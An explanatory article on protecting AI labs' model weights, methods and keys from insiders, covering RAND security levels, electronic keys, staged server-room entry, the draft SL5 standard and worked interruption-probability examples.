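# Insider Access Controls in AI Labs: Electronic Keys, Restricted Server Rooms and Who Holds the Codes

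## What AI labs must protect from their own staff

Insider access controls are the devices, rules and barriers that limit which of an organisation's own people can reach its valuable assets and what they can do with them. Banks and weapons laboratories have long used such controls. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, need them because much of their value is in a few digital objects that staff have to handle every day. The most important are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the lab's filters or monitoring.

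### The assets

A thief has good reason to go for the weights first, because whoever steals them pays only to run the model, not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A lab also cannot undo a leak. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

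Research code and methods come next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, compares stealing a training method with stealing model weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method gives them nothing to run but can be used in every model they build afterwards, if they have enough chips, data and engineers. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who stole that technique before its publication could have used it to improve each model they went on to train. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, since a person can leave the building with one in their head.

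The training cluster is the set of linked chips on which a lab trains its models. An insider can steal computing time on it or interfere with the models it is training. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now warns of privileged insiders who poison training data or alter a model's parameters. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes the same guidance more narrowly, as covering AI that outsiders use to deceive employees. The danger from insiders exists whichever description is right, because someone must have permission to change the data and parameters.

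The last things a lab must protect are its keys. An encryption key is a secret number that makes scrambled data readable again, and a signing key is one that marks software or a login pass as genuine. Many specialists think that nobody could leak terabytes of weights through faint signals such as a machine's electrical emissions, but RAND points out that an attacker could extract the key that decrypts the weights that way, because keys are tiny. A single stolen key can also give wide access. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, the intruders used one key to forge login passes and read the accounts of dozens of organisations.

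Staff can steal a lab's assets, tamper with them or lock others out of them. These threats correspond to three categories that security specialists were already using when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder adopted them in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. What each threat involves depends on the asset.

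| Asset | Theft | Tampering | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An outsider runs the full model without safeguards | The model behaves differently, perhaps without anyone noticing | The lab cannot run its own model |
| Research code and methods | A rival skips years of work | A hidden flaw enters every model that the code trains | Researchers cannot start or repeat training runs |
| Training cluster | Someone uses the lab's chips for their own ends | Someone changes the data or settings of a training run | Training stops |
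| Signing and encryption keys | The thief unlocks files or passes off forged software as genuine | Someone substitutes a key of their own, and the lab goes on trusting it | The files are still on the disk and nobody can read them |

Saltzer and Schroeder added that the biggest complication, on a computer with many users, is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

### Who counts as an insider

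CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Besides current employees, this includes contractors, vendors, repair people with a badge, and people who have left.

Access, authority or knowledge is enough to make someone an insider. A cleaner who can enter the server room has access but may know nothing about AI. A manager who never opens a weight file has authority if they can tell an administrator to give someone else permission. A researcher who has returned their badge and laptop still has knowledge. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated former employees as a workable route to a lab's methods, even for the least capable attackers.

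Insiders also come to do harm in different ways. Ines, a hypothetical engineer, maintains the software that loads a lab's model weights onto its servers.

In the first version Ines is malicious. She copies the weights to sell them, or wipes the backups after a quarrel with her manager. She may not know who she is working for. RAND notes that a foreign agency can pose as anyone and fit its story to the target's beliefs, so an engineer who thinks AI is moving too fast may hear from an agent posing as a campaigner who wants to slow it down.

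In the second version Ines is careless. She copies the weights to a less protected server to investigate a bug over the weekend, then forgets the copy is there. CISA separates negligence, where the person knows the rule and ignores it, from accidents, such as a mistyped email address, but the copy is equally exposed in both cases.

The coerced Ines does not want to do this. Someone may have threatened her family. Or a stranger may have paid her $1,000 to copy one file that looked harmless, then told her how serious that was and threatened to report her unless she continued. RAND describes the second method as a common way of creating leverage.

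Finally, an attacker may use Ines's account without her knowledge, after tricking her into giving up her password or taking over her computer. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with an out-of-date media program on an employee's home computer. The attacker in such cases is an outsider with an insider's permissions.

CISA's own list has no separate heading for the coerced or the impersonated. It sorts threats into negligent, accidental, intentional, collusive (an insider working with an outsider) and third-party. Practitioners do single them out: among the security executives whom SecureWorld quoted on the 2026 guidance, one spoke of insiders who are "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware". Another, Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint, said that malice, error and a hijacked account are very hard to tell apart when the credentials are valid. (Booth would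 also count AI agents with accounts of their own as insiders. CISA's definition covers only persons.)

Labs should choose controls with that difficulty in mind. Training helps if Ines is careless but not if she is malicious. A background check at hiring cannot reveal that someone will threaten her family three years later, and a stronger login stops only an impersonator. A limit on what Ines's account can do works in all four cases because nobody has to guess her motives.

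### Four terms and a principle with two keys

Authentication means checking that someone is who they say they are. Authorization means deciding what that person may do. When Ines types her password and touches a security key to her laptop, she authenticates. When the server checks whether her account may read a certain folder, it is handling authorization. The two steps can fail separately. Someone impersonating Ines has to get past authentication, but Ines herself passes it legitimately, so if she turns malicious, authorization is the control that still restricts her.

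Least privilege is an authorization rule that gives each person only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from treachery, but they added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. They gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example.

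Time limits on access are easy to neglect. Suppose Ines gets permission to copy weights in March, for a move to a new data centre, and still has it in September. This is called standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. Ines doesn't have to do anything to keep it, and she may have forgotten she has it. An impersonator who takes over her account in September would also get permission to copy the weights.

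The same 1975 paper contains the idea behind most two-person rules. Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege and credited the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

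A second key protects against an insider only if someone else holds it. Ines's password and security key together make her harder to impersonate, but because she holds both, they protect no better than a single key if she is malicious or coerced.

### RAND's five Security Levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on which attackers it expects. In 2024, RAND proposed five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The figures in the table, taken from a reprint by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, are rough upper bounds on a single operation.

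| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with much less skill and money but real access |
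| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND says the SL2 threat model leaves them out, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab that truthfully reports SL2 security has therefore made no claim about protection from its own staff. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates at SL3 partly because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. Insiders backed by a state belong at a higher level, since a state can bribe or threaten an employee, or train a candidate for years before the job interview. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and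 SL5 allows nobody near the weights unsupervised.

RAND based the levels on expert judgement, after interviewing 32 specialists and reviewing documented attacks. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and a draft standard for it has since appeared. The 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights, not tampering or lock-out. The 2026 follow-up adds a parallel scale for research methods, so a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

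RAND's most concrete advice on insiders is to cut the number of people who can access the weights. At SL3, it would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a channel that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network. At most 20 could make copies, and nobody would have standing access.

The number of people with access matters even when each person's output is tightly limited. In RAND's example, 50 researcher accounts each have a quota of 1 gigabyte of output per month. One person would need 1,000 months, about 83 years, to carry out a 1-terabyte model. RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part is a tenth of the file or less. One person would need about eight years to take a tenth, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

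RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The arithmetic supports a cap but doesn't settle whether it should be 20 or 60. Better interfaces make the choice easier by letting researchers do their work without being able to copy the weights.

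Restricting access to fewer people and fewer routes also makes it harder for a lab to recover access it has lost. RAND's SL5 measures include an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative access and any system for retrieving a key. This leaves no back door for a thief to find, but if the lab loses the key, it loses that copy of the weights. An assessment of any door, server or key at an AI lab should therefore cover who can get in, who can act alone, and who can get back in when something breaks.

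## Electronic keys and what they prove

Security staff use the word "key" for three things. A door card is a plastic card with a chip that opens doors. A login security key is a small device, often the size of a thumb drive, that a person plugs in or touches when logging in to a computer. A cryptographic key is a secret number, such as a lab's encryption and signing keys. The door card and the login security key are electronic keys, which are devices that hold a secret and use it to prove to a door or computer that they are genuine. That secret is a cryptographic key, which is one reason people confuse the three.

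Ines, the hypothetical engineer, uses all three kinds of key on an ordinary day. She holds her card to the reader at the entrance, then logs in at her desk by entering a PIN and touching her security key. Later she restarts a server, which needs a decryption key to read the weights on its disk. She also releases a new version of the software that loads the weights, signed with a signing key so that the servers will accept it. She takes the card and the security key home with her, but if the lab has set things up well, she never sees the decryption key or the signing key.

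The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for electronic keys. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) gives the current rules for logins, which replaced a 2020 edition. The guidance on door cards dates from 2018, although the trade site Biometric Update reported revisions to the underlying card standards in 2024. These documents are written for federal agencies and do not bind private AI labs, but a lab can apply the same standards to its own keys.

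### Challenge and response

A good door card proves that it holds a secret without sending the secret to the reader. It does this in three steps:

1. The reader picks a random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the card.
2. The card computes an answer from the challenge and its secret, and sends the answer back.
3. The reader checks that the answer fits the challenge.

The card reader can check a card's answer without knowing the card's secret. To take an example with small numbers, suppose the secret is 7 and the reader has two public numbers, 33 and 3. The reader sends the challenge 5. The card multiplies seven 5s together to get 78,125, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14. The reader multiplies three 14s together to get 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the number it sent. Only a card with the right secret could reliably produce the 14.

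The next morning the challenge is 6 and the correct answer is 30, so a recording of yesterday's 14 is useless. A thief who breaks into the reader doesn't find the 7 either. (Anyone could work out the secret from numbers this small. Real cards that use this method, called RSA, work with numbers about 600 digits long.)

The challenge must not repeat, or an old recorded response would work again. In its chapter on *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, NIST asks for a challenge of at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values. Some systems keep the same secret in the card and at the checking end, so they have to guard it in both places.

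### Door cards that can be copied

Many older door cards send the same number every time, and the reader looks it up in a list. Any device that receives the number once can send it again, and the reader cannot tell the copy from the original. The bulletin *PIV in PACS* (2009) warned that people could easily clone or counterfeit the cards already in use at many US federal buildings.

NIST was blunter in its 2018 guidance, writing that checking a card's fixed number gives "little or no" confidence in who is holding it. It gave a guard's glance at the printed card a similarly low rating. NIST still kept the number on the card because a door system needs a way to look up which card it is reading.

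A card that can answer challenges may also carry a fixed number, and buying such cards adds no protection if the door readers check only that number. A lab that moves into a rented office should therefore find out what the existing readers check. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of measures for AI developers, recommends a second proof of identity at the doors of critical areas, partly because someone may have cloned a badge.

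### Why a login key resists a fake page

An attacker who wants Ines's password can build a copy of the lab's login page and send her a link. If she types the password there, the attacker has it. One-time codes from a phone app offer limited protection, because the attacker can use the fake page to pass her code straight to the real site and log in as Ines.

A login security key blocks this attack even if Ines notices nothing. When she registers the key with the lab's login site, the key creates a secret that works only for that site's address. If a fake page's address differs by one letter, her browser gives the key the fake page's actual address, the key has no secret for it, and the login fails. NIST counts a login method as resistant to fake pages only if it works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

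The smart cards of US government staff use a stronger version. The card signs its answer together with details of the encrypted connection, so the answer fails if an attacker forwards it over a different connection. This works even if the attacker has obtained a false certificate, the digital document used to verify a site's address.

Malicious software on Ines's own laptop might try to use the key while it is plugged in. NIST's strictest level requires a deliberate action for each login, such as pressing a button on the key, and a secret that cannot leave the hardware. The second rule excludes keys that synchronise across a person's phone and laptop, because their secrets are designed to be copied. Even a key that meets both rules protects only the login. Once Ines has logged in, malicious software on her laptop may be able to act through her open session.

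### What a PIN or a fingerprint adds

Anyone who picks up a key can use it unless it also requires a PIN. Ines's PIN can be much shorter than a password because it never goes to the lab's servers and the device limits the guesses. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password that is the only protection on an account, but accepts a PIN of four digits and recommends six. The device must stop working after at most ten wrong entries in a row. Ten guesses give a thief a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a random four-digit PIN, and a 1 in 100,000 chance with six digits. People do not choose PINs at random, so the guidance also recommends rejecting common ones such as 123456.

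A fingerprint is harder to hand over than a PIN, but the sensor accepts any reading similar enough to the stored one. NIST calls for sensors that match a stranger's finger no more than once in 10,000 tries, and says they should reject the right person less than 5% of the time. It allows biometrics (fingerprints, faces and other bodily traits) only in combination with a physical device, and it rules out voice recognition.

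The door-card guidance says that biometrics make a card non-transferable, but that is true only if the door always requires a biometric check. For logins, NIST says that people must always have a non-biometric alternative. If that alternative is a PIN, Ines can lend a colleague her key and tell them the PIN.

### Keys that staff can use but not read

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device, usually in a server room, that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. It protects keys that belong to the lab rather than to one person. When Ines releases her software, her computer sends the module a short digest of the file. The module checks that her account may request a signature, then signs the digest with the key inside it. It returns only the signature, so Ines has no copy of the key to sell or lose.

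Decrypting the weights takes an extra step, because a terabyte file is too large to pass through the module. A common arrangement is to encrypt the file with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key that stays in the module. The server sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts it and returns it. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights in its own memory.

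The arrangement is vulnerable at the last step, when someone who controls the server could copy the data key or the decrypted weights, even though the master key is safe. A module also can't distinguish a proper request from an improper one if both come from an account with permission. But the arrangement gives the lab one place to limit, count and refuse requests, and a former employee whose account no longer works has no copy of the master key.

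### What a valid credential proves

When a door opens or a login succeeds, the system has established only that the right secret was present and produced a correct answer. The lab infers that Ines is at the door because it gave her the card and assumes she still has it.

| Check | What a success shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Something sent the right number | The card is a copy |
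| Challenge and response | The card's secret was in use just now | Someone else is holding the card |
| Card and PIN | Whoever used the card also entered its PIN | The owner shared the PIN, or someone watched them type it |
| Card and fingerprint | The sensor accepted a finger as the owner's | The sensor made an error, or someone forced the owner |

None of these checks can detect what a staff member plans to do. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a company conference room. He was on the staff, but according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the complaint alleges that he had no authority to use that room.

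If an employee lends out a badge, its scans no longer show that the employee was there. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, was in China in early December 2023 when a colleague scanned his badge at a US office on three different days, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Prosecutors claimed the colleague was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Challenge and response would not have helped, because the badge was genuine, but a fingerprint check at the door probably would have.

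The badge scans hid Ding's absence, but the theft did not depend on them. The Justice Department's announcement of the charges, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, says that Google had given Ding access to the confidential information for his job. The indictment alleged that he got the material past Google's leak-detection system by pasting it into a notes application, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those to a personal account.

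A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge later threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, but let the theft counts stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

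A thief who has both Ines's badge and her PIN can pass every check that relies only on those two things. The lab's main defence is then to cancel the badge quickly. NIST advises organisations to assume that a lost key has been stolen, to set a time limit for cancelling it, and to let the owner report the loss with only one proof of identity. An impostor could use this process to lock Ines out for an afternoon, but NIST considers it usually worse to leave a stolen key active.

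If the thief instead forces Ines to open the door herself, she will pass a fingerprint check too. Requiring several people to present their cards at once makes this harder.

### Issue, review and withdrawal

A key proves nothing about Ines if the lab gave it to someone else. NIST requires whoever runs the accounts to record every key attached to each account, with the date and time of each change. When anyone adds a key, the system must notify the account's owner by a separate route, so Ines finds out if an impersonator adds one in her name.

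Under a contentious NIST rule, a person adding a new key to an account must log in at the strongest level the account already supports or at the level of the new key, whichever is lower. Anyone with the password to a password-only account, including someone who stole it, can therefore add a strong key. Sakimura (2025) raised the possibility of account hijacking through these rules in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*. A lab can avoid most of the problem by handing each new employee their first security key in person. It should probably hand over two, since NIST encourages a spare, though it must then cancel both when the employee leaves.

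A small delay can do the most damage when access is being withdrawn. On 18 February 2025 a US government contractor fired twin brothers in a single video call. It shut off one brother's account during the call but missed the other's. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the second brother spent the next 56 minutes issuing commands on the company's network. The Justice Department, which describes the episode as lasting several hours, says the brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information. The second account had been legitimate that morning, and nothing on the network showed that its owner had since been fired. A company that is about to dismiss someone with this much access should remove that access before the call starts.

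Cancelling a credential in a central database may not stop it working everywhere at once. NIST lets door systems keep a local list of recently validated cards if checking each card live is impractical, provided the list is updated regularly. If a lab updates its list every night, a card cancelled in the morning might still open doors until that night. Copied cryptographic keys are harder to revoke. If someone leaves with a copy of the data key for a set of weights, closing their account does not disable the key. The lab has to encrypt the weights again with a new key, and the old key will still decrypt any encrypted copy that person has already taken.

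Labs also need to know which keys have not been returned. Biometric Update reported that government auditors could not determine the size of this problem among departed employees and contractors at the US Department of Homeland Security because the department's records were incomplete.

A change of job is easier to miss than a departure. Tomas, a hypothetical contractor, installs cooling equipment in a lab's server hall in March and refurbishes its canteen in April. He has not left and nobody has stolen his card, so nothing prompts anyone to act. Cancelling the card would be wrong, because he still needs it to enter the building. The error is that his name remains on the list of people who may enter the server hall, so his card still opens that door. NIST treats that list as a matter of authorization, which it leaves outside the card system.

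Somebody therefore has to review the list. The person responsible for the server hall can do this better than the office that prints the cards, because that person knows who is working there. Giving each entry an end date is safer still, because access then ends even if nobody remembers to remove it. Tomas's access to the hall, for example, lapses on 31 March unless someone renews it.

### Logs, and who controls them

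An access log records which credential opened which door or account, and when. It cannot stop Ines from copying a file, but it may deter her if she expects someone to read the log. It also helps investigators afterwards. However, a door log doesn't show who carried the card, and it misses anyone who follows a colleague through. In Ding's case, a colleague scanned his badge at an office in the United States while he was in China, so the log placed him at the office. Google's security staff discovered this from surveillance footage, a second record that the badge scan could not alter.

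How long a lab keeps its logs also matters. RAND recommends cameras and 90 days of access logs for computing facilities. Google learned of Ding's outside business at the end of 2023, so a 90-day log would have covered the December badge scans. But the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates his uploads to between about May 2022 and April 2023. A lab that also kept its network logs for only 90 days would have deleted the records of all those uploads before anyone had a reason to look.

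A log deters a person only if somebody else controls it. According to prosecutors, one of the dismissed twins deleted a Department of Homeland Security database and a minute later asked an AI tool how to clear system logs, the news site The Record reported. An administrator who can erase the log has much less to fear from it than colleagues who cannot. The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to a separate system, run by different people, where nobody can change existing entries. RAND recommends unchangeable backups for this reason. The administrator may still be able to stop new entries from being sent, so the people who run the second system should treat a sudden stop as a warning sign.

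## Staged entry to restricted server rooms

Data centres usually place areas inside one another, with a check at each boundary and the most valuable machines in the middle. The inner areas are restricted zones, which only named people may enter. Each boundary needs its own access list, so that the lab can let someone with a valid badge into the canteen but not the server hall.

### Zones inside zones

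Nuclear security specialists have developed this design in the most detail. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has taught it in a training course on protecting nuclear sites. One chapter, Rodriguez's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (2007), models a site as nested areas with a protection layer between each one and the next. In a data centre, the areas are the site, the building, the data hall (the large room housing the servers), the cage (a locked enclosure in the hall) and the rack (the cabinet holding the machines). The table shows what a lab might check at each boundary, with invented headcounts.

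| Boundary | People allowed through | What the check should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Site gate | 1,500 | The person or vehicle has business on the site |
| Building entrance | 600 | The badge is genuine and still valid |
| Data hall | 60 | The badge's owner is present, and is on the hall's list |
| Cage | 20 | The person is on a shorter list, and is not alone |
| Rack | 4 | The person has a job to do on that machine today |

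The number of people who can open each door matters as much as the locks. Duggan and Scharmer, in *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat*, another Sandia paper, expect fewer insiders to have access at each successive layer. If all 60 people on the hall's access list can also open the cage, the cage still delays a burglar but doesn't reduce the number of insiders who can reach the servers.

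Each layer also has more than one way through it. Rodriguez counts walls, ducts, windows and loading doors along with the staff entrance, and notes that a typical site has hundreds of routes for an intruder. Some skip a zone. If the back wall of the cage is also a corridor wall, an intruder can cut through it from the corridor without entering the hall. If the cage's mesh stops at a raised floor, a person may be able to crawl underneath.

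### Vestibules, escorts and a second person

An ordinary badge door checks one badge and then lets in anyone who walks through before it closes. Security staff call this tailgating. It needs no bad intent on the part of the first person, since most people hold doors for colleagues. An access vestibule, also known as a mantrap, prevents it with two interlocked doors and a small space between them:

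1. Ines presents her badge at the outer door and steps into the vestibule.
2. The outer door closes and locks behind her. The inner door cannot open until this has happened.
3. Sensors or a guard check that she is alone.
4. She proves her identity again at the inner door, which then opens.

If one of the checks fails, the inner door stays shut until a guard comes. When the computers that run such doors fail, the doors can also keep out the lab's own engineers. A vestibule is good at counting people, but it doesn't control what Ines does once she is inside. Two colleagues planning a theft together can go through one after the other.

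Anyone who needs to enter a zone without being on its list should have an escort, an authorized person who stays with them the whole time and can stop the work. A temporary badge does not replace an escort. Duggan and Scharmer treat temporary unescorted access as equal to full authorized access, so a technician whose visitor's badge opens the hall for one afternoon counts as an insider for that afternoon.

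Under a stricter rule, two-person presence, nobody may be alone in a restricted zone, however senior or trusted. This differs from two-person authorization, where a second person approves an action and can do so remotely.

### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2026 a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, applied all these measures to AI labs. It sets out what a lab would have to build to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's Security Levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies worked on the technical side. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy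 chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document.

The document is a non-binding draft, version 0.1, and is deliberately partial. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting security features designed into chips, and leaves most other controls to existing government standards and later versions. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that the team has since begun prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading labs.

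Thiergart and colleagues took their facility rules from US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms where staff handle secret material. They divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any machine with a network connection to the protected models and secrets must be in a Red Zone, even if it is a terminal in a San Francisco office. A Black Zone has no network path to those models and secrets, and may be in the same building as a Red Zone.

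Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier around each Red Zone. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with interlocking doors, sensors to detect tailgating, and a check of at least two proofs of identity. *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs v15*, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), is less strict about vestibules. It recommends them only where practical, to block the view and muffle conversation.

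Without a fingerprint check, a vestibule doesn't prevent people from sharing credentials, although Thiergart and colleagues write that vestibules do. A coworker who has borrowed Ines's badge and PIN can pass through alone, as the sensors require.

Only people at the top of the draft's five Sensitivity Levels, a clearance scale for lab staff, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below the top, needs continuous escort by someone with the top clearance, and the lab must log what they do. Two authorized people must also be present at all times. On a plain reading, an escorted visitor does not count as one of the two, so each visit requires two cleared people.

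Under this rule, researchers one level below the top clearance would need an escort to work at their own desks, because terminals on the protected network must be inside Red Zones. A lab could avoid this by giving many more people the top clearance, but the draft reserves that clearance for custodians of the weights, and the scale is meant to keep their number small. A later version will probably have to separate the rooms where people use the network from the rooms that house the weights.

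Red Zones also need alarms on every entry point and motion sensors inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock the protected material in approved containers when they leave (closed storage), and within 5 if they don't (open storage). The draft simplifies the ODNI rules it draws on, which allow 15 minutes for open storage too if other layers of security surround the room, and 5 if they don't. Both definitions suit documents better than computers. Staff can put a folder in a safe at night, but a server has to keep running, so a data hall looks like open storage.

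Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager must then certify that the building meets the rules. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The doubt is fair, because the certifier would be an insider working for a company that has spent heavily on the building and wants to use it.

### When an alarm comes in time

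Whether a response time of 5 or 15 minutes is fast enough depends on how long the intruder still needs when the alarm goes off. Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a standard textbook on physical protection, puts this at the centre of design. According to Purvis's summary of her formula in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (2013), deterrence has little value, and a good system detects attackers with high probability and delays them long enough for someone to respond.

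Another chapter of the Sandia course, Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), turns this into a rule. Detection at a layer is timely if the guards' response time is shorter than the time the intruder still needs to finish. The last layer where this holds is the critical detection point, and an alarm after it comes too late. The probability of interruption is the chance of detecting the intruder at or before that point.

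Analysts can estimate the chance of interrupting an intruder with a method called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the method at Sandia for use on a programmable pocket calculator. The appendix *EASI Model* in Garcia's textbook includes the chance that an alarm reaches the guards. The full method also lets the delays and the response time vary. A simpler classroom version treats the times as fixed and leaves out communication failures, and it is enough for an example.

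Suppose an outsider has to get through four layers to reach a server, and the guards need 280 seconds to arrive. Sensors may detect the outsider at the start of each layer.

| Layer | Chance of detection | Delay | Time left at the start of the layer | Timely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building entrance | 0.3 | 30 seconds | 420 seconds | Yes |
| Data hall | 0.7 | 90 seconds | 390 seconds | Yes |
| Cage | 0.8 | 180 seconds | 300 seconds | Yes |
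| Rack | 0.5 | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | No |

The guards arrive too late only if the first three layers all miss the intruder. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.042 = 0.958. The rack's sensor doesn't raise this probability, because guards responding to its alarm would arrive 160 seconds too late.

Small changes in response time or delay can greatly change the probability of interruption. If the guards take the draft standard's 5 minutes (300 seconds), detection at the cage is no longer timely, because the intruder also needs exactly 300 seconds from there. The probability then falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79. Ten more seconds of delay at the rack would restore it to 0.958. Adding 10 minutes of delay at the building entrance would not help, because the intruder would still need only 300 seconds after reaching the cage. With a 15-minute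 response, no alarm in this building would be timely and the probability would be zero.

The figure of 0.958 covers only the guards' arrival. Matter defines the whole system's effectiveness along a path as the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards then overcome the intruder. If the second probability were 0.9, the system's effectiveness would be about 0.86. Nuclear sites in the United States estimate the second probability with simulations and mock attacks.

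The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, and an insider can make that assumption false. If someone in the alarm room silences the sensors at the hall and the cage, an outside accomplice faces only the sensor at the building entrance, and the probability of interruption falls from 0.958 to 0.3. Duggan and Scharmer therefore want a site to treat its alarm station, and the panels that carry the sensors' signals, as targets too. They also recommend tighter access to the places where staff manage the access lists, since anyone who can edit a list can admit themselves or an accomplice.

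### The same building against an insider

Ines has a badge that opens the building, the hall and the cage. Duggan and Scharmer set both the chance of detection and the delay to zero for a person with normal access to a layer, because the door is meant to let that person in. Ines is not supposed to open the rack. The sensor there has a 0.5 chance of detecting her, but she needs 120 seconds and the guards need 280. They therefore have no chance of stopping her in time, although they would stop an outsider about 96 times in 100.

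The zero calls for some caution because it comes from a model of burglars. Duggan and Scharmer decline to calculate a probability of interruption for insiders, arguing that protection against them depends heavily on procedures that nobody can test statistically. Their colleague Duran similarly writes in *Probabilistic basis and assessment methodology for effectiveness of protecting nuclear materials* that a physical protection system gives "minimal protection against the insider threat". The guards might still catch Ines afterwards from the camera footage, but by then she may have copied the weights or wrecked the machine.

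More fences and thicker doors would not change her result. Staged entry slows outsiders, but a lab has to limit insiders by controlling who gets in, who accompanies them and what they can do at the rack.

Admission is the simplest of these to control. If Ines's job does not require access to the cage, removing her from its list puts her in the same position as an outsider from that door onwards. In the example, the cage then has a 0.8 chance of detecting her with 300 seconds left, which raises the probability of interruption from zero to 0.8.

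A companion instead cuts the response time. The guards are 280 seconds away, but a second person in the cage is already there, so even detection at the rack can come in time. That person must notice and be willing to act, and neither is certain, so mere company may not be enough. In the best arrangement, according to Duggan and Scharmer, two people need separate keys or codes to get in, and each does a different part of the job and checks the other's work.

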